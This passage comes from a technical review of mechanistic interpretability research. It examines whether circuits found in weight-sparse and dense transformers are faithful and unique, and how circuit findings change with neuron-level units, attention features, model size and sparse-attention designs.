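Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train the most capable models this way. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on line endings. These results show that the translated signals can control the dense model, but not that it uses the same circuits.

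### The case against the pruned circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (LessWrong, February 2026), a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment and questioned its interpretation. The replication used two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and a simplified IOI with "him" or "her". On the third task, choosing a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

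The researcher then looked for signs that pruning had created a mechanism instead of finding one:

- **A nonsense task.** Pruning had to find a circuit that followed a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". It found one that gave the required word more than 95 percent probability. The circuit had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.
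- **A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attends evenly to all tokens. It still works because the remaining value channels are close to zero everywhere except at names.
- **Units with new roles.** In one pruned circuit, a unit is active on female names. In the full model, the same unit is active on male names.
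- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In the simplified IOI prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore find the right pronoun from the first name, or choose the opposite of the second person's gender. The researcher ran pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such prompts, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

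Part of the problem is that a transformer rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. Suppose ten units each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, while others together add 30 in an unrelated direction. The stream has length √(10² + 30²) ≈ 31.6, so after rescaling to length 1, the answer's share is 10/31.6 ≈ 0.32. If pruning keeps one of the ten units and reduces the unrelated part to 2, the share is 1/√(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45, so one unit now has a stronger effect than all ten did before. When the researcher held the rescaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling isn't the whole problem.

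Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness, but argued that pushing a model's activations into unnatural states should harm performance much more often than help it. That is probably true of random cuts, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations for the ones that give a low loss, so it can find the rare cases that help.

An important limit of the objection is that the researcher set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits in most comparisons. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments, but praised the evidence that units change roles. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more units. The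 four tests don't show how often circuits found with averages have the same faults.

The researcher blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. The objection therefore applies most to the 16-fold figure, which depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks. It applies less to the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in the full model.

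To remedy this, another reply proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded units to remove, so as to do the most damage. Suppose a kept unit contributes 1 to the answer, and two discarded units contribute 3 and −3. Removing both discarded units changes nothing, so the circuit looks complete, but removing only the one that contributes 3 lowers the total from 1 to −2. A faithful circuit should survive any choice that isn't tailored to the random noise in each prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial ablation in a method that splits a trained model's weights into simpler parts.

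### Later tests of sparse weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the pruning problem by studying one weight at a time. They set a single MLP weight to zero in the otherwise intact model and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech".

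Each rule was tested by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and work reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
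|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

This evidence supports the claim that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on finding a circuit. But about 85 percent of the nonzero weights tested in the best model had no reliable rule, and a rule shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

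Zeroing weights after ordinary training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruned image models had more modular weights but slightly larger circuits than the dense model at equal faithfulness. When ablated activations were replaced with averages, the pruned models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all units. The replacement method may explain part of this difference, because the pruned models tolerated averages less well. When activations from other images were used instead, a model with 70 percent of its weights removed still had larger circuits, but one with 90 percent removed showed no clear difference. The pruned models were also far denser than Gao and colleagues' models, which kept 1 weight in 1,000.

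Sparse models may also solve a task through different connections from dense ones. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of the same transformer to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The overlap between groups of connections in the dense version and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero was low and sometimes close to chance. The ten top-ranked attention heads seemed to match much better, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. A circuit from a sparse model is therefore weak evidence about how a dense model does the same task, unless something like a bridge connects the two.

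## Whether the small circuit found is the one the model uses

A small circuit can perform a task and still be a poor account of how the intact model performs it. The argument that the model works through the circuit has four premises:

1. The circuit performs the task about as well as the full model when everything else is ablated.
2. Inside the intact model, it does the same computation as it does alone.
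3. No other circuit performs the task equally well by a different computation.
4. The model handles all the test prompts in the same way.

High faithfulness supports only the claim that the circuit can do the task alone. Completeness is a stricter standard, which requires a circuit to contain every parameter that affects the behaviour. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a complete circuit is both sufficient and necessary. But completeness is hard to check because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for those that are removed.

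### Two circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues set out to find circuits for one task that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP, a method that resembles Edge Pruning but sets cut edges to zero, so that the circuit has to work without help from a partner prompt. (They call a circuit that can do this a sheaf.) Training minimises

L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

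The first three terms favour a circuit that gives the right answer, has few edges, and leaves behind a model that can't do the task. The last term is their addition, and it penalises edges that belong to an earlier circuit R:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and l_e is the trained parameter that controls edge e's switch. The value σ(l_e) is close to 1 when the switch is likely to be on.

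On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 component edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two circuits. On eight other sets of prompts, the two circuits were each at least 91 percent accurate and overlapped by 5 to 11 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't have a unique or nearly unique mechanism inside a model.

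They describe the IOI overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice that. Two random sets of these sizes would share 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges. Other pairs from the same study overlap far more:

| Pair of IOI circuits | Edges | Shared edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair described above | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |
| First two in a series of 20, with the penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 27 |
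| First two in a series of 20, without the penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |

Without the penalty, two runs that differ only in their random seed share 11 times as many edges as expected by chance. The search therefore strongly favors certain edges, but it can still succeed when the penalty pushes it away from them. This is good evidence that a sufficient circuit need not be unique, but it does not show whether the intact model uses both circuits.

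Chen and colleagues distinguish their finding from self-repair, arguing that the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation. Their complement tests make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges (93 percent) in place, but the rest of the model is then only 46 percent accurate, slightly worse than guessing. If the two circuits ran independently side by side, the second should have kept working. It may depend on the 96 shared edges, or it may work only when the rest of the model is inactive.

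The complement scores are also a product of the search, since one of the training terms rewards circuits whose removal ruins performance. The search sets every cut edge to zero and adjusts the mask until the correct name scores highest, so it may create a path that the intact model doesn't use, as pruning did in the weight-sparse models on the nonsense task.

### What twenty circuits share

The overlap shrinks further when more circuits are compared. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the IOI circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6 percent, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, the number of shared edges was 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

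But an edge that the search picks nine times out of ten has only a 12 percent chance of appearing in all 20 circuits. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 different edges. The actual circuits covered 7,382, so they overlap much more than random circuits would.

The 11 shared edges also achieve more than 90 percent accuracy on their own, so the other 900 or so edges in each circuit add less than 10 percentage points. Two circuits can differ in most of their edges and still get most of their accuracy from the same few. Chen and colleagues did not reduce each circuit to a minimal one before comparing them, so the low overlap may largely reflect edges that neither circuit needs.

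Overlap also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times on IOI and rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent. When the circuits had to match the model's whole next-token distribution, the minimum overlap was 34 percent. For docstring completion, the same change raised the minimum overlap from 11 to 34 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter target merely retains edges unrelated to the task. However, many more circuits can rank one name above another than can reproduce everything the model predicts, and a circuit that explains the model should do more than pick the right name.

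ACDC gives more stable results, but the circuit it finds depends on the arbitrary order in which it tests the heads in a layer. With interchange ablation, 174 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, or about half the edges in an average circuit.

### A three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest subset that could still do IOI. They found a chain of three edges that was 86.7 percent accurate. It runs from the token input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and from that head to the logits. They then removed only these three edges from the full model.

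| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Token input to first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP to head 10.7's value input | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to logits | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, but together the three clearly matter.

The pattern is odd for a chain, because cutting any one link already stops information from passing along it. Once head 10.7's edge to the logits is cut, for example, cutting its value input can affect the answer only through the few components after it, yet this second cut lowers accuracy by 68 percentage points. Chen and colleagues don't explain why. At 31 percent accuracy, the damaged model also usually ranks the wrong name higher. If the cuts had only removed information about which name to choose, accuracy should have been near 50 percent, so they probably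 also disturb later layers.

The three-edge circuit may rely on a mechanism that the mask created. Wang and colleagues had identified head 10.7 as one of the heads that, in the intact model, attend to "Mary", the correct answer, and lower its score. The three-edge circuit keeps no edges into the head's query or key, so the head attends equally to every token in the prompt. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The circuit would then get the right answer from a head that normally works against it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it follows from which edges the circuit keeps.

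Most IOI circuits seem to need these edges. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80 percent. But when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names, they again found accurate circuits without any of the three. They conclude that the core is essential only if one treats IOI as a single task.

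However, each half of the split is an easier task. The answer is always the first name in one half, which has prompts such as "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", and always the second name in the other. A circuit can succeed on either half by copying the name in a fixed place, without detecting which name occurs twice. So the circuits for the separate halves don't show that a model can do IOI as a whole without the core.

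### Why different subsets can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why circuits should not be unique. Suppose that four edges raise the right name's lead over the wrong one by 5, 4, 3 and 2. The first and last add up to 7, and so do the middle two. These are two circuits with no edge in common and the same result. With thousands of edges, such coincidences become very common. The general argument has four steps:

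1. Treat a circuit's scores as a baseline plus a fixed contribution J_e(x) from each edge e that it keeps. On N prompts with m scores each, every edge then has a list of D = N × m contributions.
2. Suppose that no contribution is larger than B, and divide the possible totals for circuits with s edges into cells of width δ. There are at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells.
3. Count the circuits. A model with E edges has "E choose s" circuits with s edges. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two must land in the same cell and give nearly the same scores on every prompt. If a cell is crowded enough, it contains two circuits with little overlap.
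4. Suppose that the full model's preferred answer always leads by at least γ. A circuit whose scores differ from the model's by less than γ/2 then gives the same answers.

The argument depends on the assumption that contributions add up, which ignores the rescaling of the residual stream and requires later layers to respond in proportion to their inputs. This approximation is reasonable for small changes, but it may not hold for these circuits, which leave out about 97 percent of the edges.

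The counting argument is also weaker than it seems. In the proof, an edge is the whole output of a head or MLP, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. The formula in step 2 allows at least 2^D cells, so the count can force two circuits into the same cell only if D is below 156. Even with a single logit difference per prompt, 156 prompts are too many. Counting all 32,491 component edges raises the limit, but matching every logit would exceed it on a single prompt, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

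There is another gap between steps 3 and 4, because two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but may both disagree with the full model. The proof closes this gap by assuming the circuits' scores stay close to the model's. It makes it plausible that alternative circuits are common, but the evidence that they exist in real models comes from the experiments.

The example with four edges also suggests that the model adds up many contributions, and that several subsets happen to be large enough on their own. In the intact model, all four contributions are present and the lead is 14, so on this interpretation neither pair is the mechanism, and the pairs aren't two separate mechanisms either. Chen and colleagues favour a similar view, in which behaviour emerges from a dense set of partly redundant contributions.

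Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible explanation, so a biased search can't account for their results. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states, and the same algorithm matched different parts of the network. These networks had no attention, so the results don't show how common multiple explanations are in transformers.

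### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and has to repeat the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each of the resulting 75 circuits on the words from every condition.

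| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands shared only 37 percent of their edges, but circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, 39 percent. On average, circuits did almost as well on other conditions as on their own. But Pythia-1.4b's circuits for rarer words scored 92 percent on more common words, while its circuits for more common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words, which probably explains the gap.

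A further test added edges from one band's circuit to the core shared by all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others, whereas adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The added edges probably include many that several conditions share, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes them as found in a single condition. The gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit, yet in a separate analysis in the same study, edges unique to one condition contributed almost nothing. If many of the added edges are shared, it is less surprising that they also help on other bands.

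In the separate analysis of Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap, in this model and in every other except the smallest. A stable core can therefore exist even when few edges appear in every run. Chen and colleagues report the edges common to all 20 of their circuits, but not those common to most, so the two studies may disagree less than their titles suggest.

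The researchers also checked whether their method could distinguish different mechanisms by training small transformers to use two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, they confirmed in six models that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked equally well on fresh data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms when each belongs to a different condition.

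Transfer tests can't rule out two separate mechanisms. If a model had two ways of copying that each worked for both rare and common words, both circuits would pass every test. The study acknowledges that its results fit either several independent routes or a single computation that different subsets of edges can support. The heads provide better evidence for a single mechanism, because in Pythia-1.4b the core common to all conditions included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

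The researchers also took the intact models and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from another prompt. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the words came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so this test provides little evidence about how the model found it.

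A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Only Pythia-410m's circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

Some published circuits may look more complete than they are because the test keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component, so a high score doesn't show that the selected edges are enough. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping every outgoing edge raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

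### One circuit, several computations

A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms, as in the mixed circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition and the box questions. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both of the circuits found on the separate tasks, 15 percent were only in the addition circuit, 55 percent were only in the box circuit, and 2 percent were in neither.

They then looked for the same problem within what researchers normally treat as a single task. They wrote variants of each task, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another.

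| Task | Works in both directions | In one direction only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts asking for that object, but only 0.27 on prompts asking for the eighth. The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because failure in only one direction is ambiguous. One variant may need everything the other needs, plus something extra. Edge overlap was a poor guide here too, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one.

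The usual search averages each edge's score over all prompts, so Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first. They list the edges that matter most for each prompt, group prompts with similar lists, and search for a circuit in each group. In all seven of the clearest pairs of variants, this largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, each group's circuit clearly worked on a different variant, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random grouping produced such a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it can suggest where mechanisms differ but can't confirm that they do.

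These results don't contradict the copying experiments. Changing how common the words are leaves the required computation the same, whereas adding a third person or asking about a later object may change it. In both cases, the important test is whether a circuit works on the other kind of prompt.

Even without real differences between prompts, a circuit depends on which ones the researcher happened to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as an estimate from a sample:

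C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

Here Ŝ(e) is edge e's estimated importance, A is the rule for selecting edges, and Λ stands for settings such as the number of edges to keep. A new sample changes the estimates, so edges near the cut-off may enter or leave the circuit. Researchers seldom report this uncertainty. Repeating the search and keeping the edges found in most runs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends, reduces the noise but doesn't correct a bias that every run shares.

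### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit may also be necessary for a task only because the model needs it for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They selected the top 10 percent of heads and MLPs for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

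| Circuits found with EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task but varied so much between prompts that they hardly describe the task as a whole.

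The search method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A description of "the IOI circuit" in terms of heads and MLPs may therefore reflect the method more than IOI.

Selecting edges instead of whole components seems to help, since the addition and box circuits of Rai and colleagues did badly on each other's tasks. Two tasks can use the same MLP through different connections, which a list of components would not show.

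Small circuits can also work on prompts other than those used to find them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for grammatical agreement with 18 neurons and one attention head. The circuit scored 78 percent for necessity and 83 percent for sufficiency, and it scored similarly on sentence patterns not used in the search. The researchers had first narrowed the search to one part of the model. That part as a whole scored 88 percent for sufficiency, and its components outside the circuit had little effect on agreement. These results are much better evidence that the model uses this circuit than sufficiency alone would be, but they don't show what the model does outside the part that was searched.

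## What changes with model size, context length and unit of analysis

Most of the circuits described so far come from small models and prompts of a few dozen tokens. How well the findings apply to large models and long texts depends partly on the unit researchers count. An attention head is far larger than a neuron and may do several jobs at once, so counting the parts of a circuit with 18 neurons and one head can make it seem smaller than it is.

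### Circuits made of single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports circuits of individual MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, a model about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, replaced the activations of the low-ranked ones with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing those 200 did nearly as much damage as removing every neuron. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, but the figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position at which it is in the circuit.

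Many researchers have considered single neurons poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to unrelated things, so they train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. This result depended on ranking the neurons by relevance patching, because they did somewhat worse than SAE features when ranked by integrated gradients.

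Circuit size also depended on where in the MLP the researchers counted. Earlier comparisons had counted the numbers in an MLP's output, which gave circuits about 100 times larger than counting neurons did. An MLP computes its neurons, then mixes them into an output vector, which has 4,096 numbers in this model. One active neuron can change all 4,096, so it can count as thousands of units when measured at the output.

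The circuit is much less sparse when measured in connections instead of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, for a faithfulness above 0.8. That is too many for a person to read in a diagram, though a list of 200 neurons is readable. The researchers report that the 100,000 are 10 percent of the candidate connections, but 1,000 neurons allow only about 500,000, so the share would be nearer 20 percent.

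The same study traced how the chat version of the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one that favours naming a capital. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

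This is evidence that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. But the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they made sense. The scaling factors also ranged from −4 to 4, which can push neurons well outside their normal range. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

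### What one edge between features contains

The method behind these neuron circuits treats each head's attention weights as fixed numbers, so the circuits don't explain why a head attends where it does. Attribution graphs, which link features, usually make the same simplification, so they don't explain this either. Fixing the weights makes the effect of one feature on another a simple sum. A single edge in the graph may therefore represent an effect that passes through many heads.

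Suppose two features are three layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer. In each layer, information can go through one head or skip them all, which gives 13³ − 1 = 2,196 routes that use at least one head. If the features are ten layers apart, there are about 138 billion routes, and more if routes through different tokens are counted separately.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this explosion by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The part of the edge that goes through attention is then a sum over that layer's heads:

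Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) α_h

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions in the residual stream, V_h and O_h are head h's read and write matrices, and α_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. An edge of strength 0.6 may come from one head that contributes 0.6, or from three that contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. The method's drawbacks are that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and that an edge may describe only the prompt being analyzed.

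Sometimes it matters which heads carry a signal, and a graph that adds the heads together hides this. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, whether a banana is yellow and then whether it is red. In both cases, features at the word "banana" fed the later features that decided the answer, but a different set of heads carried the signal depending on whether the colour was right. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the information that determined where the heads attended, the model's answer changed from yes to no.

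One attention edge can also have several causes. If "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier in the text, the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The heads that copy the name attend to "Sue" partly because it follows "Mary" and partly because it is an aunt's name, and each reason contributes separately to the attention score. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to stop the copying. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

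### Several functions in one head

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that attention heads are the wrong unit of analysis. They hypothesize that one head can hold several functions and that one function can be spread over several heads, which they call attention superposition. To separate the functions, they trained a replacement for each attention layer, made up of thousands of small units. Each unit writes in only one direction in the residual stream, and only the most active units contribute at each token.

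| Model | Heads per layer | Learned units per layer | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from one original head. A quarter combined two heads, an eighth combined three, and the remaining eighth combined four or more. One unit that predicts "you" when the text repeats a phrase was split almost equally between two heads.

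An addition example shows how narrow the units can be. For "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A circuit that lists the heads involved doesn't show these separate pieces of information, so a count of heads or edges can make the computation look simpler than it is.

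The choice of unit also changes the density. At one token, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B uses all 32 of its heads but only 0.4 percent of the learned units. However, He and colleagues chose both the number of units and the number active, so the 0.4 percent doesn't measure how sparse the model is. Groups of units also share the weights that decide where to attend, so the units aren't fully separate, and many are never active.

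### Circuits in larger models

The number of edges in a circuit doesn't have to grow with the model. The circuits in CodeLlama-13B, for instance, are about as large as some in GPT-2 small, although they perform a different task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it tests five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on the same text-rating tasks, such as rating grammar, similarity of meaning or the quality of an answer.

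One study ranked the edges with the position-aware method PEAP, then ran the model on a partner prompt that called for a different rating and restored the top edges to their original values. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Five edges were enough for judging answers in Gemma-3-27B. The four exceptions were all in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the largest model did not need the most edges.

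These numbers probably understate how much of the model is involved in forming a judgement. A restored edge carries its value from the original run, and an edge near the output may already carry the finished rating. Restoring five edges can therefore be enough to recover the judgement even if the model needed more edges to form it.

The edges the search selected varied more in the larger models. On Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B also used mostly the same components across tasks, but the edges agreed less, and the top edges varied with the sample of prompts. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that several equivalent pathways carry the judgement in larger models.

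The copying experiments on Pythia models also suggest that larger models have more redundant pathways, since circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped only about half as much in the largest model as in the smallest. But a larger model also has more edges with similar scores, so small sampling errors can change which ones reach the top 200. Either this or real redundancy could explain the low overlap. Removing the proposed pathways one at a time and then together would be a better test of redundancy.

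### Large models that select their keys

Some of the largest open models now limit how many keys each query can read, mainly to save computation on long texts. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe such designs in recent DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen, MiniMax and LongCat models. Dense attention is still common. Of the 27 releases from 2026 that they could classify, 17 combine different kinds of attention.

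*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model in which each query reads at most 2,048 earlier tokens. A small extra network, the indexer, first scores every earlier token s for the query at position t:

I(t,s) = Σ_j w_tj max(0, q_tj · k_s)

Each indexer head j compares its own query q_tj with a key k_s, and w_tj sets how much that head counts toward the token's score. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to match the dense model's attention weights, summed over all heads. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens with the 2,048-token limit in place.

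A query at the end of a 131,072-token text that attends to 2,048 keys uses 1.6 percent of those available. Earlier queries have fewer keys available, so the density over the whole text is about 3.1 percent. DeepSeek found no substantial loss compared with the dense predecessor, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts. But the sparse model had extra training, which could hide a small loss.

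HiLS attention, described by Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, learns which chunks of text to select through the text-prediction task itself. The model divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and learns a summary key for each. Each query reads the 32 highest-scoring chunks, or 2,048 tokens, plus a window of about 512 recent tokens. The weight of a token in a selected chunk is the chunk's weight multiplied by the token's share within the chunk, so a token with a 0.2 share of a chunk weighted 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1. Because the chunk scores affect the output, training can improve them.

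The table compares HiLS with full attention. The 345-million-parameter models use the same method of encoding positions, and the tests match the training length.

| Model and text length | Test | Full attention | HiLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345M, 8K tokens | Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| | Several needles | 98% | 95% |
| | Following variable assignments | 36% | 72% |
| 345M, 256K tokens | Perplexity | 7.53 | 7.51 |
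| | Several needles | 30% | 79% |
| | Following variable assignments | 7% | 42% |
| 7B, mostly short texts | Average over general tasks | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| 7B, various lengths | LongBench, a set of long-text tasks | 28.0 | 33.2 |

The last query attends to almost a third of the text at 8,000 tokens but only about 1 percent at 256,000, so the results at the longer length are a much stronger test of sparsity. The 7B comparison isolates the effect of sparsity less well because the HiLS model also encodes positions differently. With the same encoding as the full-attention model, it scored 30.0 on LongBench, while the full-attention model, extended to longer texts by a standard method, scored 31.7. The general tasks are a weak test of sparsity because most of their prompts are only about 1,000 tokens long. Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch, and it matched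 full attention on benchmarks averaging under 64 tokens, which fit inside the window.

### Why thousands of keys are not a readable circuit

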